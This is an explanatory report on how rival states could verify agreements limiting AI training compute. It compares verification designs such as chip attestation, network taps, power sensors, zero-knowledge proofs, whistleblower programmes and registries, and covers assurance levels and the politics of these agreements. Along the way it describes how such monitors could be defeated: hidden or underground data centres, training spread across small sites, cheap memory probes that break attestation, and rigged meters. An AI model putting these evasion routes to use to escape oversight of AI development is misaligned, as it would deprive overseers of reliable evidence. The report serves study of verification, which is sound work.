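Commercial satellites can make out objects less than a metre across, including specialised cooling units, and infrared cameras can show heat from a building whose purpose is disguised. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to plan inspections. But Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could build a data centre underground or inside a power plant, or pump its heat into a large body of water. They also warn that rough measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations.

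A single site drawing tens of megawatts would probably attract attention if it had no obvious purpose, while one drawing a megawatt or two could pass for ordinary industry. This is a judgement based on power draw, not a measured detection rate. A small site is also less of a threat by itself, because 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to reach the limit. But 30 such sites could together train one model to that limit in about three months, if they could manage with little communication.

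Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, since a determined state can evade them, but evasion carries risks. For example, few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, so a state that hired one would have to rely on the company's staff to keep the project secret.

### People who might talk

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would report it. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. Real chances are not independent, because a state would pick loyal staff and watch them closely.

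Whistleblowers need a safe way to report. An employee under surveillance can't rely on encrypted messages, so Baker and colleagues propose that the prover regularly send all relevant staff to a building secured by the verifier. Because everyone would go, a visit would not identify anyone as an informer. There, employees could read some of their employer's declarations in confidence and point out anything that contradicted what they knew. An employee who did not know about a secret training run might still know that a hall declared idle had been in use for months.

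Rewards can encourage insiders to report undeclared computing. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. But there, a government was protecting people who reported a company. Under an AI agreement, an employee might be reporting their own government to a rival state, which many countries would treat as treason. The agreement would have to make such reports legal, and potential informants would have to trust that the protection would last.

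Interviews can expose people who did not mean to reveal anything if their accounts contradict one another. The questions would have to stay within an agreed scope, or the interviews would become a way to collect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they advise against developing them because they could be abused.

Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared computing without the prover's permission by recruiting informants, intercepting communications and breaking into computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But other states can't easily check an agency's evidence, and the agency may refuse to publish it for fear of exposing a source. States with weak agencies would have to rely on the stronger agencies of other states.

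These methods can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, because a state would need people to falsify a chip registry or rig a power meter. They may become less effective as AI systems do more of the work of developing AI, since a secret project would need fewer engineers. It would still need people to build the site, connect the power and replace broken machines.

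## Assurance against cost, delay and disruption

In every design described so far, stronger evidence means more expense, delay or inconvenience. The table compares the designs and marks each estimate "est.", followed by the name of whoever made it. Most estimates come from people who proposed or support the design. For example, the three-year figure for a guarantee processor is the target in Ammann and Dalrymple's essay for IFP, a Washington think tank.

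| Design | What each party must trust | What defeats it | Fits existing chips? | Overhead | Time to deploy | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the AI chip | Both: the vendor. Verifier: nobody has tampered with the machine | A memory probe costing under $1,000 | Yes, recent ones | Under 5% on an H100 (Nvidia's figure) | Now; 3.7 to 7.9 years for stronger hardware (est., Petrie and Aarne) | Product, broken in independent attack tests |
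| Guarantee processor (flexHEG) | Both: its design, manufacture and casing | A trojan, or a casing opened without trace | Partly, as a modified network card | 0.5% of the chip's computing power (est., Petrie and Aarne) | 3 years to a prototype (est., IFP), then manufacture | Paper |
| Formally verified monitor | Both: the specification, proof checker and chip | A missing requirement or faulty hardware | Yes, as a separate device | None on the AI chips | No estimate | Verified software survived one red-team trial; no treaty monitor exists |
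| Network taps | Each: its own processors. Both: optical parts they can inspect | Signals that bypass the taps | Yes | Milliseconds of delay | A few months to a demonstration (est., Cankaya and colleagues) | Simulation, and hardware tests of the hashing step |
| Replay | Each: its own computers in the sealed room | Work missing from the records | Yes, with repeatable software | 1% of a run's computing to check 1% of it | No estimate; pilot under way | Experiments; attackers broke early schemes |
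| Zero-knowledge proofs | Each: the mathematics and its own programs | Work missing from the records | Yes, for integer models | 72 to 94 times ordinary processing per proved request (FlashProve) | 3 years to a demonstration for training (est., Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Prototype for inference, paper for training |
| Power and current sensors | Both: the sensors. Verifier: the recordings that calibrate them | Secret training during calibration | Yes | None | No estimate | Experiments on single chips |
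| Filling the memory | Verifier: the timing of replies | Data fetched from a neighbouring machine | Yes | 0.1% to 3.3% of working time (est., from samdorey's figures) | No estimate | Prototype on a hobby computer |
| Chip registry and inspections | Verifier: the chips' identities. Prover: the inspectors | Smuggled or secretly made chips | Yes | None | Almost immediately (est., MIRI) | Paper, with nuclear precedents |
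| Whistleblowers and interviews | Employees: the promise of protection | A small, loyal team | Yes | None | At short notice (est., Baker and colleagues) | Established in other fields |

Attestation and replay look weak partly because outsiders have attacked them. Nobody has been able to attack a complete version of most of the other designs, so their lack of reported flaws is not evidence that they are secure.

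### What more assurance costs

Simple devices are easier to trust but provide less information. An inspector can check an optical splitter under a microscope, but the splitter can't determine whether the traffic passing through it is permitted. A building's electricity meter is just as easy to understand, but its readings can't show whether chips ran at 40% or 50% efficiency, a difference that could hide a forbidden run. A guarantee processor could examine the work itself, but it might need about a billion transistors, any of which could be part of a trojan.

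Evidence that reveals more violations also reveals more secrets. Baker and colleagues compare three ways to examine a prover's declarations. A fixed program can return only "pass" or "fail", but its designers must anticipate every method of cheating. Human auditors can design new tests in response to what they find, but they learn something confidential from each intermediate result. To prevent leaks, an agreement could go as far as physically isolating volunteer auditors. If AI agents become reliable enough, they could adapt their tests as people do and then have their memory wiped.

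Even a narrow report can reveal more than intended. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a record of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can store these reports and analyse them years later with better AI. A prover therefore has to consider what future systems might infer from them, which nobody can test today.

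New hardware offers stronger evidence, but it is expensive and slow to arrive. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. At $30,000 each, replacing that many would cost $120 billion. Fitting each one with an external sensor would cost $4 billion if the sensors cost $1,000 each. The sensors would leave larger margins of error, but the parties would not have to wait for a new generation of AI chips.

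Some checks also interrupt legitimate work. In the fleet of 200,000 chips, filling all memory and disks with random data once a month would lose as much working time as switching off about 6,600 chips. Leaving out the disks would reduce the loss to about 200 chips, but the prover could then keep a forbidden model on a disk.

### Six layers and the flaws they share

No check is perfect, so Baker and colleagues recommend combining several layers of checks. The six they propose are security features in AI chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each layer includes a mechanism for checking each of the four claims a verifier must establish, so a complete layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Baker and colleagues also list 15 other methods, including satellite images and financial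 audits, but consider them too limited or too easy to evade to form a layer.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and how many violations the layers catch together depends on whether this is true. Suppose three layers each catch half of all violations. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss a violation with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%. Six such layers would catch 98.4%. But if one flaw causes every failure, all the layers miss the same violations, and adding more layers with that flaw would still catch only 50%.

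The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the prover knows a trick that defeats every layer. For each layer still to catch half of violations overall, it must catch 62.5% when the prover has no such trick. Three layers then catch

0.8 × (1 − 0.375³) = 76%.

Six layers catch just under 80%, and adding more layers cannot raise the figure above 80%. Finding and removing the shared flaw would therefore help more than adding a seventh layer.

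Some flaws shared between layers of verification are visible in the designs. Network taps and power meters collect different evidence, but both rely on secured computers to compare it with the declared work, so a prover that compromised those computers could defeat both layers. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies all depend on the same employees, so a state that confined its secret to 20 loyal people would weaken all three. Intelligence agencies could still intercept messages or break into computers.

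The layers overlap most in the search for hidden data centres. One proposed defence is a chip that blocks forbidden work wherever it is. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this defence is only partly independent of other methods, because the parties must first find the factories that make chips and the older chips that lack the feature. Smuggled chips that never entered a registry could escape several layers at once.

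One layer of verification can sometimes help protect another, because insiders may expose an attack on the technical checks. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing design normally requires several levels of approval and leaves a paper trail.

Counting six independent layers overstates how much independent evidence there is. It seems safer to count three sources: the AI chips, the devices around them and the people who run them. For hidden sites, the verifier would rely mainly on people and chip tracking.

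### How much assurance each purpose needs

Few buyers of AI services need evidence that would convince a hostile state. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an outside audit provides. Brundage works at AVERI, the non-profit that took part in the Gemini test. The costs and dates below are the paper's estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

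| Level | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Cost (est.) | Ready (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Company statements and a few weeks of tests | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Direct evidence gathered over months | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Near-term goal |
| AAL-3, high | Continuous access to all the company's activities | Rigged monitors or chips, and collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
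| AAL-4, very high | Attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, destructive tests of sample chips and surprise inspections | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced ones. They think AAL-4 may eventually be necessary to verify US-Chinese cooperation on safety standards, though they considered it infeasible in January 2026.

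The dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon. Late 2027 looks too early for AAL-4, which relies partly on attested hardware, because no update can fix the memory encryption in Intel's existing processors. The cost estimate of $5 million a year also looks low. Across 200,000 chips, that is $25 per chip per year, which could hardly pay for special monitoring equipment on each one.

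#### A company's audit

A company that audits itself can find its mistakes, but outsiders have to trust what it reports. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the US and China already have initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but says self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

Hiring an outside auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 is a reasonable way to reassure customers and insurers, who mainly worry about carelessness. Rival companies could also test each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models earlier that year. Tests of public models would not cover models a company kept for its own use.

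#### An evaluator inside the laboratory

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao, the evaluators would have the same access as employees, including to training as it happens, and agreed checkpoints would apply when a model showed specified dangerous abilities.

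An embedded evaluator with full access would come close to providing AAL-3. The evaluator could notice a skipped safety test before the model's release and talk to the people who skipped it. But the evaluator would see only the projects the company revealed, on computers the company controlled. If the company was colluding with its government, the dangerous work could take place elsewhere.

The arrangement would also be hard to extend to rivals. The Chinese government would have little reason to believe an American evaluator, and a Chinese evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic could learn what the company wants to protect. A government could more easily use its own embedded evaluators to check what it tells a rival about its own companies.

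#### A domestic regulator

A regulator can compel developers to answer questions only where the law gives it that power. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, Zhao explains, but the rules apply to companies offering AI services to the public in mainland China. The rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development. In the United States, no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

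Regulators also need staff and computers. Delo puts the annual budget of the main US testing centre at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI, and some lack technical expertise. Neither the US nor China can give the other reliable information about its companies until it has that information itself. Stronger domestic oversight would therefore help an agreement, even though neither country would accept the other's results as proof.

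#### Rival states

When the parties are rival states, the evidence has to be reliable even if a government helps its companies cheat. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects that verifying extremely sensitive work will require serious investment in data centre security. This is a reason for a first agreement to cover limited claims about commercial data centres rather than claims about military ones.

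### How soon the systems could be ready

Harack and colleagues made the most optimistic broad forecast, writing in July 2025 that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years. They assumed that developers could train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve rapidly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Their detailed forecast is more cautious than "a few years" may suggest.

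| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues are optimistic because chips are physical, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms, and because cryptography has succeeded in securing the internet. They also argue that states would not need speculative technological advances. These are good reasons to expect that a system is possible, but they don't establish how long it would take to build and secure one. If serious work had begun immediately, five years would have ended in mid-2030.

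For flexHEG, the IFP essay proposes a three-year public programme costing about $30 million. The programme aims to produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which is level 5 or 6 on the nine-level technology-maturity scale, and industry would then develop the final product. If manufacturers waited for the prototype, Petrie and Aarne's estimates for production and for the retirement of older chips would bring the total to 7 to 11 years. A modified network card could arrive sooner because it would fit existing servers.

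Early funding was less than half of the proposed $30 million, even at the highest estimate. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in general, announced in 2025. But $30 million is small compared with the cost of replacing chips, so money should not be the main obstacle for a government that wants the initial research.

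These forecasts are not independent, because Brundage co-wrote the auditing paper, the Oxford report and the paper on the six layers, and Harack co-wrote two of the three. The agreement between the forecasts shows that a group of specialists considers the problem solvable, but it can't replace tests by people who expect the designs to fail.

The 2026 pilots by Amodo and Lucid should provide some of the missing evidence, although success on a few servers would not settle whether the tools work across whole data centres. Amodo says developers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one kind of rule. For instance, a system that proves chips are only running a finished model may be little help in checking a rule about training data.

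### Research that both countries could trust

On 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published a paper on how the two countries could develop such tools. They first draw lessons from past cooperation and consider how far cooperation on verification could go. They then examine how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. For example, "this model is safe" is too vague to check, but "the model with this hash scored below 20% on this weapons test" is specific enough.

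They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Most of the designs in the comparison table fit one of these. Audits, interviews and inspections are forms of oversight. Zero-knowledge proofs give mathematical evidence about a computation. Network taps, power meters and guarantee processors add monitoring to the infrastructure. Each approach can check something another misses. A proof can show that a recorded answer came from a certain model, a tap can show that the answer left the building, and an inspector can look for machines that produced no record.

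Shih and colleagues also consider how to research these mechanisms in a way that both countries trust. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and finding arrangements acceptable to both countries would still require more research, tests, and discussions with officials and industry. There is some Chinese interest outside the group in such work. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that outsiders should not have to rely on a developer's own records.

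Joint research is valuable because a state is more likely to trust a device after trying to break it. But a dishonest state would also learn from the tests how to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details for open review and keeping others secret. Daley would give the most sensitive tests to a jointly trusted panel, which would publish its conclusions and their uncertainty but not its methods. The panel would help only if both states believed it, so it might be wise to begin with harmless models and public data, just as Britain and Norway began with radioactive cobalt.

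Verification research has preceded an agreement in the past. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions, and these methods later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI will require much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises that countries run in parallel.

### Politics and the speed of AI

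Sceptics doubt that better devices would produce an agreement. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, said in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). This is largely right today, since no complete system has passed an independent test against attackers as capable as a state. There is less reason to think it will always be true, because inspectors could soon count known chips and researchers can already replay some AI work exactly.

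The political doubts are harder to answer. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that Vice President JD Vance has asked whether China would also pause if the United States did. Verification could show whether China had paused once both countries had agreed to, but it can't give either a reason to agree. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese companies are trying to catch up with American models and expect AI systems that rapidly improve themselves to be a long way off. They would therefore gain little from a slowdown. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that binding agreements with real enforcement are probably impossible for now and suggests that the two countries work on AI safety in parallel.

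Daley adds that a country with a large and lasting lead would have little reason to accept monitoring. Even if both countries wanted limits, they would have to agree on how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how often they might mistake an earthquake for an explosion, but governments had to decide how much risk to take. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

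Daley fears that better monitors could make agreement harder. A prover worried about spying would release less data, leaving the verifier with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more access, which would make the prover worry more. Daley proposes designing monitors so that the prover can check what they collect, keep and disclose. Network taps that release only hashes are a step toward this, but he considers it unproven that any system could achieve it against a state.

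Technical progress could also outpace the monitors. As an illustration, if better algorithms halved the computing needed to train a model of a given ability every year, a model that takes 30,000 chips 96 days today would take 3,750 chips the same time after three years, and about 234 after seven. A guarantee processor that arrived in seven years might then have to detect a hidden site less than a hundredth of the size its designers had in mind. Models can also gain abilities by doing more computing when they answer, which a limit on training would not cover.

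Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement is likely to keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. If governments needed longer, they could also limit the manufacture or purchase of chips. This would slow the growth of hidden computing but place a heavy burden on everyone who uses AI.
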